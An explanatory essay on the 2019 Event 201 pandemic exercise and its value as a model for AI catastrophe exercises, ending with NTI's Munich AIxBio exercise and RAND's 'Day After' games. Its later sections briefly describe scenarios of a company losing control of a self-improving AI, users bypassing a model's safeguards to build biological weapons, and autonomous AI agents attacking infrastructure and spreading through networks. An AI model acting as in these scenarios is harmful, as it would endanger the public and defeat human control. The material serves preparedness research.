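# Event 201 as a Precedent for AI Catastrophe Exercises

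## What Event 201 was and how it was run

Event 201 was a tabletop exercise about a fictional pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. It took place at the Pierre hotel in New York on the morning of 18 October 2019, about ten weeks before the first public reports of the illness later named COVID-19. Fifteen people from business, government and public health played the members of an imaginary emergency board and discussed what they would advise as the virus spread around the world.

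The timing made the exercise famous, and made it an obvious precedent for people who design exercises about AI catastrophes. They can read it as a model or as a warning. Both readings depend on how the organisers ran the exercise and how much they let the participants decide.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a Baltimore think tank that works on epidemics and biological weapons, hosted Event 201 with the World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker, funded it. According to the center's *Event 201*, the world sees roughly 200 epidemic events a year, and the name refers to a severe pandemic as the 201st.

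### Tabletop exercises, functional exercises and wargames

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an invented emergency and guides the participants, known as players, in discussing what they would do about it. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), separates a basic form from an advanced one. In the basic form, the scenario stays constant while the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced form, the facilitator keeps adding information by written message, staged telephone call or video, and the group responds each time. Exercise designers call each new piece of information an inject, and each round of update and response a move. Injects are normally scripted, and WHO (2017), the World Health Organization's manual on simulation exercises, defines an inject as something the organisers insert to draw out a specific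 response.

In a functional exercise, people carry out their tasks instead of describing them. Staff open an operations centre, make calls and issue orders under time pressure, but supplies and vehicles usually stay where they are. The US government's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) assigns the real movement of resources to a larger type, the full-scale exercise. Both types can reveal failures that nobody knew about, such as an emergency number that rings unanswered, whereas a tabletop exercise brings up such a problem only if someone at the table already suspects it.

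In the strict sense, a wargame is a simulation in which the players' decisions change what happens next. Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions* quotes the wargaming specialist Peter Perla, who says "the flow of events shapes and is shaped by decisions" of the players. Many people use the word more loosely. In Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?*, a reporter who watched Event 201 called it "a kind of wargame for disease". Official usage varies too, since FEMA allows for games whose consequences the organisers have written beforehand.

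Wargames also differ in purpose. In RAND's *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020), the defence analyst Sebastian Bae separates analytical games, built to produce new knowledge, from educational ones, which let people learn by doing. Bae counts Event 201 as educational. Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins Center, who led the exercise, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, "Our exercises are primarily educational tools." The label fits Event 201's purpose better than its mechanics, because Bae also writes that decisions in a wargame have consequences and so create a feedback loop, which Event 201 lacked.

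### The earlier exercises

Event 201 was the Center's fourth large exercise for senior leaders. Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005) simulated smallpox attacks. Clade X (May 2018) simulated the deliberate release of a new pathogen. PreventionWeb's *Clade X exercise* describes it as a day of mock National Security Council meetings in which ten players acted as US government leaders.

Bae classes Dark Winter as an analytical game because it revealed how badly prepared the federal government was for a large health crisis. The Center says all four exercises were meant to educate senior leaders, so the distinction between the two categories depends partly on what observers later took from an exercise. Event 201 dealt with cooperation between governments and companies, and unlike in the earlier exercises, many of its players came from companies.

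### The morning at the Pierre

Toner told Contagion that an exercise of this kind takes more than a year to plan and costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". In Event 201, play lasted three and a half hours before an invited audience of nearly 130. The public could watch a livestream, and in their press release (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019) the hosts also invited people to register for a simultaneous virtual exercise.

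The players sat as the "Pandemic Emergency Board", a notional body with the job of guiding the public and private response. Seven of the fifteen worked for companies, among them Marriott, Lufthansa, UPS and Johnson & Johnson. Three were serving public officials, from the Chinese and US disease-control agencies and Singapore's central bank. The Gates Foundation, one of the hosts, had its own head of global development at the table. Three players matter for what came later:

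- George Gao, director-general of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention.
- Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA and deputy national security adviser under President Obama.
- Jane Halton, a former head of Australia's health and finance departments, who chaired the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a body that funds vaccine development.

Pre-recorded news broadcasts and live briefings by "staff" presented the scenario, followed by moderated discussions that each covered one topic. The exercise began three months into the simulated outbreak, with more than 500,000 cases worldwide. In April 2020, Melissa Metos and Kasen Scharmann described in the magazine Diplomatic Courier what the board advised in each discussion.

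The first was about medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment. Medicines, masks and ventilators were in short supply, and countries were tempted to hoard them. The board wanted the World Health Organization (WHO) to decide where supplies should go. Its members expected so much central authority to cause distrust, so they also asked the WHO to brief the public daily and commit to reforms.

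The board leaned towards keeping trade and travel open. It accepted travel advisories and limited restrictions, but argued that heavy ones would hurt the countries already struggling most. It also argued that governments should subsidise critical routes at risk of collapse. Transport workers would need a reserve of protective equipment.

By the time of the finance discussion, markets in the scenario were crashing. The briefing projected 30 million cases and three million deaths within three months, and said world output would fall 11% after one year and 25% by the second. The board said money should go first to stopping the disease, because the economy could not recover until that happened, and that governments and the World Bank should borrow heavily to pay for it.

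The discussion of communications came last. In the scenario, cases had reached 4.2 million, false stories were spreading about health workers and minorities, and some political leaders were spreading disinformation. The players wanted employers, faith groups and local institutions, which people still trusted, to pass on accurate information. They also thought social media companies should accept that they were broadcasters and work with health officials. They wanted governments to regulate companies that refused, but did not call for platforms to be shut down.

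An epilogue video then ended the story, and the morning closed with an immediate debriefing, which people who run exercises call a "hot wash". Freethink reports that guests could pick up a plush toy of the virus on their way to lunch.

### The scenario

The invented disease was CAPS, short for coronavirus acute pulmonary syndrome. Its designers modelled it largely on SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2003, but changed it so that people with mild symptoms could pass it on. In the fact sheet *CAPS* (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019), the virus had lived in fruit bats for years and had reached domestic pigs, which it made only slightly ill. One mutation let it infect pig farmers in South America, and a later one let it pass efficiently between people.

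According to the Center's scenario page, the outbreak starts on pig farms in Brazil. The virus spreads slowly at first, then faster in hospitals and clinics, and "explodes" when it reaches the crowded, low-income districts of South American megacities. Air travellers take it to Portugal, the United States and China, and then to many other countries. A few countries control it for a time, but travellers keep bringing it back, and eventually every country loses control.

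| Assumption | Value in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Average number of people each case infects, when nobody is immune (R0) | 1.74 |
| Time from infection to symptoms | 5 to 7 days |
| Share of cases needing hospital | about 50% |
| Deaths among hospital patients | about 14% |
| Deaths among all cases | 7% |
| Early growth in total cases | doubling every week |
| Vaccine | none in the first year |
| Deaths after 18 months | 65 million |

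The assumption about vaccines was pessimistic but not strange for 2019, when no country had licensed a vaccine against any human coronavirus. In an article reproduced in LittleSis' *Event 201*, Toner defended it by pointing to SARS, MERS and several bird flu viruses, none of which had a vaccine. Toner said vaccine development is slow and difficult without an immediate market. The scenario did include one drug, a fictional HIV antiviral called extranavir, which helped the sick but did little to slow the spread. It was scarce, so the players had to ration it.

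The scenario ends at 18 months with the disease still spreading. The pandemic has begun to slow, but only because fewer people are left to infect. It will continue until there is an effective vaccine or until 80 to 90% of the world's population has been exposed to the virus. After that, CAPS will probably remain as a childhood disease.

### What the players could not change

*Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019), which describes the epidemic model used in the exercise, is dated 11 October, a week before the exercise took place. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at the Center, started the outbreak in one large South American city and then seeded 300 of the world's largest cities with between one and four imported cases each, adding cities faster as time went on. In each city, half of those infected fell mildly ill and recovered. The other half fell severely ill, and on average 14% of them died,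 giving the overall fatality rate of 7%. R0 varied between cities from 1.1 to 2.6, averaging 1.7.

The case counts shown in the exercise left out mild illness and covered only the modelled cities, 300 around the world and 300 in the United States, so Rivers called them conservative. At a fatality rate of 7%, 65 million deaths imply about 930 million infections, roughly one person in eight alive in 2019. But the model also held the course of the outbreak steady. Rivers noted that people change their behaviour in real outbreaks, which tends to slow the growth, so leaving this out would tend to overstate the spread. The model was meant to show how a new disease could become a pandemic "in the absence of adequate control measures".

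Because of that last assumption, the board's advice could not change the outcome. Control had already failed in the model, and the news broadcasts and the ending had been recorded, before anyone at the Pierre proposed a measure. Even if the players had agreed in the first discussion on a perfect plan for sharing out the antiviral, the death toll in the epilogue would still have been 65 million. FEMA's description of an advanced tabletop exercise has the organisers work player decisions into the scenario as it unfolds, but the Center's account of Event 201 mentions no such step. The briefings were live, so staff could presumably answer a question or adjust their emphasis, but the players controlled only what they said to one another.

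This design is reasonable for teaching because it guarantees that every topic is covered and that a large audience sees a coherent story. But the exercise didn't test the board's ideas, so the 65 million deaths are not evidence about whether those ideas would have worked.

### The seven recommendations

The three hosts published their conclusions on 17 January 2020, as a joint call to action. These were the hosts' proposals and not a verdict by the players, though Freethink reports that the board generally supported the ideas the Center put forward on the day. Footnotes in the full text carry access dates of 19 November and 5 December 2019, so the hosts were at work on it before the first reports from Wuhan. In short form, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners asked for the following:

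1. Governments, international bodies and businesses should plan in advance how to use companies' logistics, distribution and social media in a pandemic, and should aim to have agreements ready before the next one.
2. They should enlarge international stockpiles of medical countermeasures, for instance by extending the World Health Organization's "virtual" stockpile of influenza vaccine, which consists of contracts with manufacturers.
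3. Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic.
4. Governments should put more money into developing vaccines, treatments and tests, and into the capacity to manufacture them quickly in very large quantities.
5. Global businesses should recognise what a pandemic would cost them and lobby for better preparation.
6. International organisations should give priority to limiting the economic damage, with larger and more flexible emergency funds.
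7. Governments and companies should develop ways to counter false information before the next pandemic. Media companies, for their part, should promote authoritative messages and suppress false ones.

The seven recommendations closely follow the morning's four discussions, and their emphasis on business reflects the hosts' chosen theme. The World Health Organization's manual says that the action plan following an exercise should include timelines and name the officers responsible, and that it often includes costs. The recommendations set no deadlines or budgets, and they mostly address broad groups, such as "governments" or "global business".

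The recommendations also had almost no time to take effect. A week after publishing them, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was receiving questions about whether it had foreseen the outbreak in China. It replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the scenario had never been a prediction.

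## What the exercise anticipated and what it missed

Event 201's scenario resembled COVID-19 most closely at the start. In both, people with mild symptoms spread a new coronavirus, airline passengers carried it between continents, and hospitals ran short of equipment. The two pandemics became less alike over the following months and differed greatly by the end of the scenario.

| | Event 201 | COVID-19 |
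|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | New coronavirus modelled largely on SARS | New coronavirus related to SARS |
| First known outbreak | Pig farms in Brazil | Wuhan, China |
| Deaths | 65 million in 18 months | About 14.9 million excess deaths in 24 months |
| Vaccine | None after 18 months | First authorisations within a year |
| Duration | Slowing at 18 months | Millions of excess deaths in the fourth year |
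| World output | Down 11% after one year, 25% by the second | Down about 3% in 2020, then a recovery |
| Travel | Board favours light limits | Most governments impose heavy ones |
| Shortages | Drugs, masks, ventilators | Masks, ventilators, tests |
| Misinformation | Widespread, some of it from politicians | The same |
| New variants | None | Several, including Delta and Omicron |
| Politics | Falling trust in governments | Also open revolt against masks and vaccines |

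### Deaths

In the scenario, the disease kills 65 million people within 18 months. The nearest official figure for COVID-19 is about a quarter of that, even though it covers six more months and includes deaths not caused directly by the virus. *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), a release from the Pan American Health Organization, reports the World Health Organization's estimate of about 14.9 million excess deaths from January 2020 to December 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from past trends, so they include people who died because health care broke down as well as people killed by the virus.

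A newer estimate, in WHO's *World health statistics 2026*, puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The excess deaths over those four years are still only a third of the scenario's death toll over 18 months.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of virus. CAPS killed 7% of the people it infected, whereas COVID-19 probably killed fewer than 1% before vaccines. COVID-19 was also more contagious, with early estimates of R0 mostly between two and three, against 1.74 for CAPS. The description of Rivers' model now includes a disclaimer that the model can't be applied to the real outbreak because the inputs differ. The model also didn't account for people staying at home, as they did in the real pandemic.

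### Vaccines, variants and the length of the crisis

Hosangadi (2019) wrote in *Medical Countermeasures*, a fact sheet for the exercise, that a vaccine against CAPS would probably take years and was unlikely to come in time to control the pandemic. One reason was that there was no licensed coronavirus vaccine. Some experiments also suggested that immunity from coronavirus vaccines could be short-lived, and others raised the worry that a vaccine might make a later infection worse.

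The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, less than a year after the first reports from Wuhan. In the transcript of Film Platform's documentary *How To Survive A Pandemic* (2022), the FDA official Peter Marks reads out the announcement. In the scenario, no vaccine could be available in the first year, which taken literally was wrong by only a few weeks. The larger error was that the fictional world still had no vaccine after 18 months. By the same stage of the real pandemic, in the summer of 2021, health workers had given billions of doses.

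Because the scenario left out a vaccine, it also left out public disputes over vaccination and people's refusal to be vaccinated. *Communication in a Pandemic* (Trotochaud and Hosangadi, 2019), another of the fact sheets, cited 2018 research that had found a concerted effort to spread disinformation about vaccine safety, and rumours in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that had sometimes targeted Ebola responders. The organisers expected false information to be a serious threat in any health emergency and saw few ways to control it, short of drastic ones such as jailing users or cutting off the internet. The players did discuss false stories and the politicians who spread them.

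The designers also kept the virus the same throughout. The scenario's ending, in which CAPS becomes a childhood disease, makes sense only if most people who recover stay immune. The COVID-19 virus kept changing, and people caught it again. WHO estimates that excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, which it attributes partly to more lethal variants such as Delta, and were still at 3.3 million in 2023.

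### The economy, travel and testing

The fictional recession was far deeper than the real one. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, less than a third of the fall in the scenario's first year, and recovered in 2021. Economists on a Council on Foreign Relations panel in 2020, *World Economic Update*, had been considering a fall of about 5%, and one of them called the recession the deepest in living memory.

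The finance briefing was more careful about who would run out of money. Bruns (2019), in *Finance in a Pandemic*, assumed that donor governments would redirect about 40% of their yearly aid budgets, or $80 billion, and that charities would add $20 billion. This $100 billion would fall short of the roughly $400 billion that poorer countries would need to keep their health systems working, a little more than half of their normal yearly health spending. The World Bank had a fund for this kind of emergency, but Bruns calculated that its insurance would pay only $132.5 million for a coronavirus pandemic, however many people died.

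It is harder to judge how well the exercise anticipated travel restrictions. Real travel bans let cases through, much as borders did in the scenario, but the hosts had recommended keeping travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic. In the full text of their recommendations, published on 17 January 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners listed the closure of "customer-facing businesses" among the harmful things that fear had led to in past outbreaks. Six days later the Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan, and by April governments on every inhabited continent had closed shops and borders.

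Some of those governments did keep control. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, reprinted from Nature in August 2020, names New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea as places that showed the virus could be contained. Taiwan had recorded seven deaths by then. Scott Dowell, an infectious-disease specialist at the Gates Foundation, credited such successes to "early, decisive action by their government leaders". In the Event 201 model, control fails everywhere, so no country has an outcome like Taiwan's.

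According to the same article, the exercises of the previous two decades failed to anticipate a shortage of diagnostic tests. The shortage was one of the first things to go wrong in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began sending out test kits on 6 February 2020, and three days later laboratories were reporting that the kits did not work. Many laboratories had been developing their own tests, but the FDA did not clear any until 29 February. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who had taken part in an exercise only months earlier, said that exercises often overlooked laboratory testing. Event 201's recommendations mention tests only in a list with vaccines and treatments.

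### What reviewers said of the exercises as a group

How accurate Event 201 looks depends on when the reviewer was writing. In April 2020, Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* found many of the board's predictions "proving accurate in every category they considered". At that time the pandemic's effects were mostly shortages, closed borders and crashing markets. Vaccines were not yet available for people to disagree over, and most people had not heard of any variants.

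Almost three years later, Jacob Stern assessed the pre-pandemic exercises as a group in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, a review for The Atlantic. He credits them with anticipating overwhelmed hospitals, ineffective travel bans and poor coordination between levels of government. He also finds that they underestimated how much masking policies would matter, how fast vaccines would come, and how political the backlash against both would be. They left out the succession of variants and did not anticipate how long such a crisis could last.

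Very few of these judgements are specifically about Event 201. Stern quotes the scenario's ending, in which the pandemic is already slowing at 18 months, and adds, "If only." Stern also exempts Event 201 from the complaint that exercise designers concentrated too much on influenza. Some of the other judgements fit the exercise better than others.

The quarrels between federal and state leaders, for example, appeared in Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm and Clade X, but not in Event 201, whose fictional board was international and had no state governors. Masks came up in Event 201 as a scarce supply. Diplomatic Courier lists hand-washing, social distancing and avoiding crowds as the basic measures discussed, and doesn't mention requiring the public to wear masks. Event 201 handled politics a little better than most of the exercises, since some of its fictional leaders spread disinformation themselves.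 But Scientific American reports that no exercise explored what would happen if a White House sidelined its own public health agency.

### Why the match is weak evidence of foresight

In early 2020 many people took the scenario for a forecast. Snopes' *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* corrected viral stories claiming that experts expected the new virus to kill 65 million people. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* more cautiously called the number "likely far too high", but still presented it as an estimate from a panel of experts. As a forecast, Event 201 was poor, because its most specific numbers were wrong. People found its date and its choice of a coronavirus uncanny.

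The choice of a coronavirus was fairly predictable. Two coronaviruses had already caused dangerous new diseases, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, and the designers of CAPS said they had started from SARS. In 2016, British health officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in an exercise called Alice, which hardly anyone outside the government knew about until 2021.

The date of Event 201 looks less remarkable given how many other exercises there were. Scientific American and Stern both say there were dozens over two decades. Suppose, for illustration, that there were three a year and that one in ten used a coronavirus. The chance of at least one coronavirus exercise in the year before a coronavirus pandemic would then be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, even if nobody had foreseen the pandemic.

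After a pandemic, people remember the exercise that resembled it. Crimson Contagion, another 2019 exercise, was run by the US health department. Its scenario began with tourists bringing a new influenza virus home from China and ended with 110 million Americans infected. Event 201 correctly featured a coronavirus, but its outbreak began in South America. If the 2020 pandemic had been influenza, Crimson Contagion would now be famous, and few people outside public health would have heard of Event 201.

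Many of the other matches would appear in almost any pandemic exercise. Shortages, ineffective border controls, rumours and overstretched hospitals had occurred in earlier outbreaks, so a designer could include them without knowing anything about the next one. They would count as evidence of skill only if most other designers had left them out.

The designers deserve some credit for choosing a coronavirus when most planners were thinking about influenza. Even the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out in full only for an influenza pandemic, as Bruns noted. The designers also made their virus harder to contain than SARS by letting people with mild symptoms spread it. Their reasoning about which diseases are dangerous was sound, and COVID-19 bore it out, but it gave no indication of when such a disease would appear. Hidden spread was also not a new idea, since half of those infected in Clade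 X had few symptoms or none.

### The organisers' reply

In its January 2020 statement, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that the exercise was meant to highlight problems likely to arise in any very severe pandemic. The organisers did not claim to have foreseen anything, and the Center said that the inputs for its fictional virus were not similar to the new virus. Stern likewise writes that exercises in general exist to prepare people for what might happen. On this view, a scenario only has to be plausible, so it hardly matters that Event 201's death toll was too high.

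This is a fair answer to anyone who judges Event 201 as a prediction, but it doesn't explain the misses, which matter because an exercise can't prepare people for a problem it leaves out. The players at the Pierre discussed how to distribute a scarce drug and keep aircraft flying. None of the four discussions was about whether to close schools or require masks, or how to persuade people to accept a vaccine.

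### Catastrophic Contagion

The Center's later exercises came closer to those decisions. In February 2022 it helped to run one at the Munich Security Conference about developing a vaccine quickly and distributing it fairly. On 23 October 2022 it held a larger one in Brussels with the WHO and the Gates Foundation. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Catastrophic Contagion*, the players were ten current and former health ministers and senior health officials, from countries including Senegal, Liberia, Singapore and Germany, together with Bill Gates. (Stern describes them as foreign ministers.)

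The players in the Brussels exercise again sat as an emergency advisory board, this time for the WHO and without company executives. Event 201 had opened with half a million cases and no hope of containment, whereas this scenario opened with an epidemic in one part of the world, when quick action might still have mattered. Its disease was deadlier than COVID-19 and mainly struck children and young people. Stern adds that the organisers built in public resistance to measures such as distancing, and took account of how governments regard expert advice, which exercises before the pandemic had not done.

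The players disagreed about whether countries should restrict travel or close schools. The hosts of Event 201 had made a firm recommendation on travel, but after Brussels the Center treated both questions as open and asked whether a deadlier disease, or one that mostly affected children, would justify stronger and earlier measures. It also concluded that political leaders should join health officials in such exercises, because the leaders would make the decisions.

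Eric Toner, who had led Event 201, noticed a new difficulty in Brussels, where some players were still focused on the last pandemic. "They kept coming back to, 'Well, in COVID we did this,'" Toner told Stern. COVID-19 had mostly killed old people, so governments' response to it was an uncertain guide to a disease that killed children. Planners had thought too much about influenza before 2020, and Stern warns that thinking only about coronaviruses now would be just as wrong.

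## The case for Event 201 as a model for AI exercises

The case for copying Event 201 is that a short, vivid exercise has senior people face hard decisions before a real crisis, when a bad choice does no harm. They find out which decisions they have no authority to make and what information they would lack. They can learn this without knowing when the crisis will come, and the case doesn't depend on how closely Event 201's scenario matched COVID-19.

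Writers on AI emergencies make similar points about exercises in general. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) draws explicitly on pandemic planning and recommends regular drills, but it doesn't mention Event 201.

### Preparing without a forecast

Wasil and colleagues imagine three emergencies for the US government. In one, a company loses control of an AI system it uses to speed up its own research. In another, a foreign power steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. In the third, users bypass the safeguards on a public model and use it to develop biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues give no probabilities for these events and count that as a strength of their approach. People who prepare for terrorism and pandemics also have to work without knowing what will happen or when. Sebastian Bae of RAND, a US research organisation,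 made the same point about wargames in May 2020, saying that they may not predict the future but can leave people better equipped for an uncertain one.

For each emergency, Wasil and colleagues ask how officials would notice the threat, who would pass the warning upwards and what the government could do next. Several of the gaps they find are in passing the warning upwards. A junior official might not know where to send an alarming report from an AI company, and a senior official who receives it might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. A tabletop exercise can expose both gaps in a morning if the people who would have to make those decisions take part. Wasil and colleagues also call for drills to confirm that the procedures work, and the government would need functional exercises for that.

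Akash Wasil, the paper's lead author, described the limits of the comparison with pandemics in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand the most advanced AI systems. AI threats are also more varied, and many of the most worrying ones involve systems that nobody has built yet. Any single AI scenario is therefore less likely to resemble the real event. This is a reason to prefer a method that doesn't need an accurate forecast, as long as players don't come away prepared only for the crisis they rehearsed.

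RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments will make policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some people define as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. It argues that US policy will probably develop more through responses to crises and specific incidents than through planning in advance, because AGI's effects could be so large and are so uncertain in form. If so, the plans officials already have when a crisis begins will matter a great deal. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* finds more generally that the tools needed in a crisis must exist long before it.

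During COVID-19, measures that had seemed out of the question, such as closing shops and borders, became policy within weeks. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) predicts that, with AI too, some ideas that look infeasible today will seem urgent and obvious in hindsight.

The argument is weaker for emergencies that nobody can undo. Wasil and colleagues write that the US government has few options once a foreign power has stolen a model's weights, so most of the preparation should go into preventing the theft. An exercise that opens with the disaster already under way can still help with prevention if the players then work backwards and ask what would have stopped it. RAND does this in some sessions and calls it backcasting.

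The evidence that exercises change people's minds is mostly testimony. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI system in a game where each half-hour round stood for a few months of progress. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would make better plans than any human player. *It’s Time to Rethink our Wargames* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits games with a "proven record" of helping people think through very hard problems. But it adds that they do so only if policymakers absorb the results and act on them, which did not happen with the pandemic exercises held before COVID-19.

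### The Munich exercise of February 2025

The AI exercise most like Event 201 took place at the 2025 Munich Security Conference and covered AIxBio, the use of AI in the life sciences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran it with the conference. It was the fifth in a series of joint exercises.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants and two chairs. The participants included the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, two people from the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute and a security scholar from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The exercise had three moves.

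The first move is set in July 2026, when several cities in the fictional country of Ankovia detect the same unusual disease at once. The virus is a close relative of one that usually gives children a mild respiratory illness, but this strain can invade the nervous system, and one patient in ten develops paralysis severe enough to stop them breathing. The virus shows signs of genetic engineering. Thirteen countries have reported almost 55,000 cases and 821 deaths. The players discussed how someone might have used biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, and why no safeguards had prevented it.

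Four weeks later, in the second move, there are more than 360,000 cases and the World Health Organization has declared a pandemic emergency. Investigators trace the attack to KILL-9, an extremist group that includes trained virologists. The group had posed as a biotechnology start-up and used AI tools to design the virus. AI is also speeding up work on a vaccine.

By the third move, set in August 2027, countries had begun to distribute the vaccine, but there had been more than 850 million cases and 60 million people had died. The players then became an international commission of inquiry. They considered six kinds of measure to prevent a repeat, and judged each by how well it would work, how feasible it was and how much it would hold back useful science.

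The players liked managed access best, in which developers check who their users are before giving them the most powerful tools. Incentives such as research grants that depend on following biosecurity rules also had support. Most players thought tools with built-in screening for dangerous designs would be valuable but were still immature, and one said that current ones "aren't very good". Several worried that codes of conduct would be "security theater". The players disagreed sharply about punitive measures. Controls on training data had the least support, because so much biological data is already public.

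The report has six findings. The players thought the scenario plausible and serious enough to act on now. They agreed that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop and could also make them more harmful. They doubted that existing treaties and institutions could cope, but saw many chances to intervene, such as when someone buys DNA or laboratory equipment. They wanted the developers of biological AI models to lead on safeguards, and governments to have an international forum for discussing the risks. They also warned against controls that would hold back beneficial research. Several players added that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which AI does not supply.

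The authors then made four recommendations:

1. Governments, industry and philanthropic organisations should fund research into safeguards for AIxBio.
2. National governments should establish AI safety and security institutes with AIxBio as part of their mission.
3. International partners should use a global platform to develop and spread good practice.
4. Scientists and security agencies should use AI themselves, for example to detect outbreaks and develop medical countermeasures.

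Severance and colleagues say that the recommendations are their own and don't necessarily reflect the players' views. The third recommendation includes a call for more support for the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself set up. The finding that the scenario is plausible should also be treated with some caution, because the organisers wrote the scenario and chose the people who judged it. The finding shows that a group of experienced people took the threat seriously, but not how likely such an attack is.

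Jane Halton, the former Australian health official, played in both this exercise and Event 201, and Open Philanthropy funded both. The funder had long thought well of the format. When explaining an earlier grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it listed Atlantic Storm, the 2005 smallpox exercise, among the Center's most valuable past work.

The other similarities are only resemblances. Severance and colleagues describe the design of their exercise without mentioning Event 201.

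| | Event 201 | Munich exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 15 | 14, and two chairs |
| Origin of the virus | Natural, through farmed pigs | Engineered with AI tools |
| R0 | 1.74 | 2.4, falling by 40% after 30 days |
| Deaths among all cases | 7% | About 7% |
| Total deaths | 65 million in 18 months | 60 million in about 13 months |
| Vaccine | None | From day 400 |

The similar death rates are probably a coincidence rather than a sign of copying. The Munich team took most of its figures from real outbreaks of a related virus and from COVID-19. It also avoided two of Event 201's mistakes by including a vaccine in its model and assuming that distancing and masks slow the spread.

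### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's AI exercises also resemble Event 201, but Smith and colleagues trace them to RAND's own "Day After" method and don't mention Event 201. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used the method to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems in the 1990s. So the invented crisis, the staged updates and the senior people in assigned roles are conventions that Event 201 shares with much older exercises.

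Event 201 took more than a year to plan, whereas a RAND session lasts two hours and its 10 to 16 players don't have to prepare. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, wrote in October 2025 that the team had held 52 sessions over the past year, using nine scenarios. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

#### Robot Insurgency

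Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the US president's most senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

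The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second.

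The players therefore wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating infected data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The players also learned from the sessions how little they could do. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off. They expected to need help from AI companies, which employ much of the relevant talent, and from the owners of the affected networks. In two sessions they discussed what to tell the public, but could not agree whether to encourage people to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

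Smith and colleagues call their results "an initial view". They changed the scenario slightly between runs, and they say they need many more runs to judge which policies are best. Their list of useful capabilities contains what the players happened to ask for and is not meant to be complete. They plan to give future players some of these capabilities to see whether they help. They also say it is unclear how a loss of control would unfold in reality.

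The players also varied in seniority. By the report's count, 33 of the 50 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only seven were current or former government principals, none of whom played in the third run. This shortage of principals is a bigger problem for the claim that exercises prepare the people who will be in charge than for the use of exercises to find gaps in a plan.

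#### Viral Uplift and the European exercises

A second RAND scenario, Viral Uplift, is closer to Event 201 in subject. Someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and it causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the same series, covers ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants.

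The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only amplified it. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The exercise was run ten times, so this priority is less likely to be one group's whim, but the players' preference for surveillance doesn't show that it would have contained the virus.

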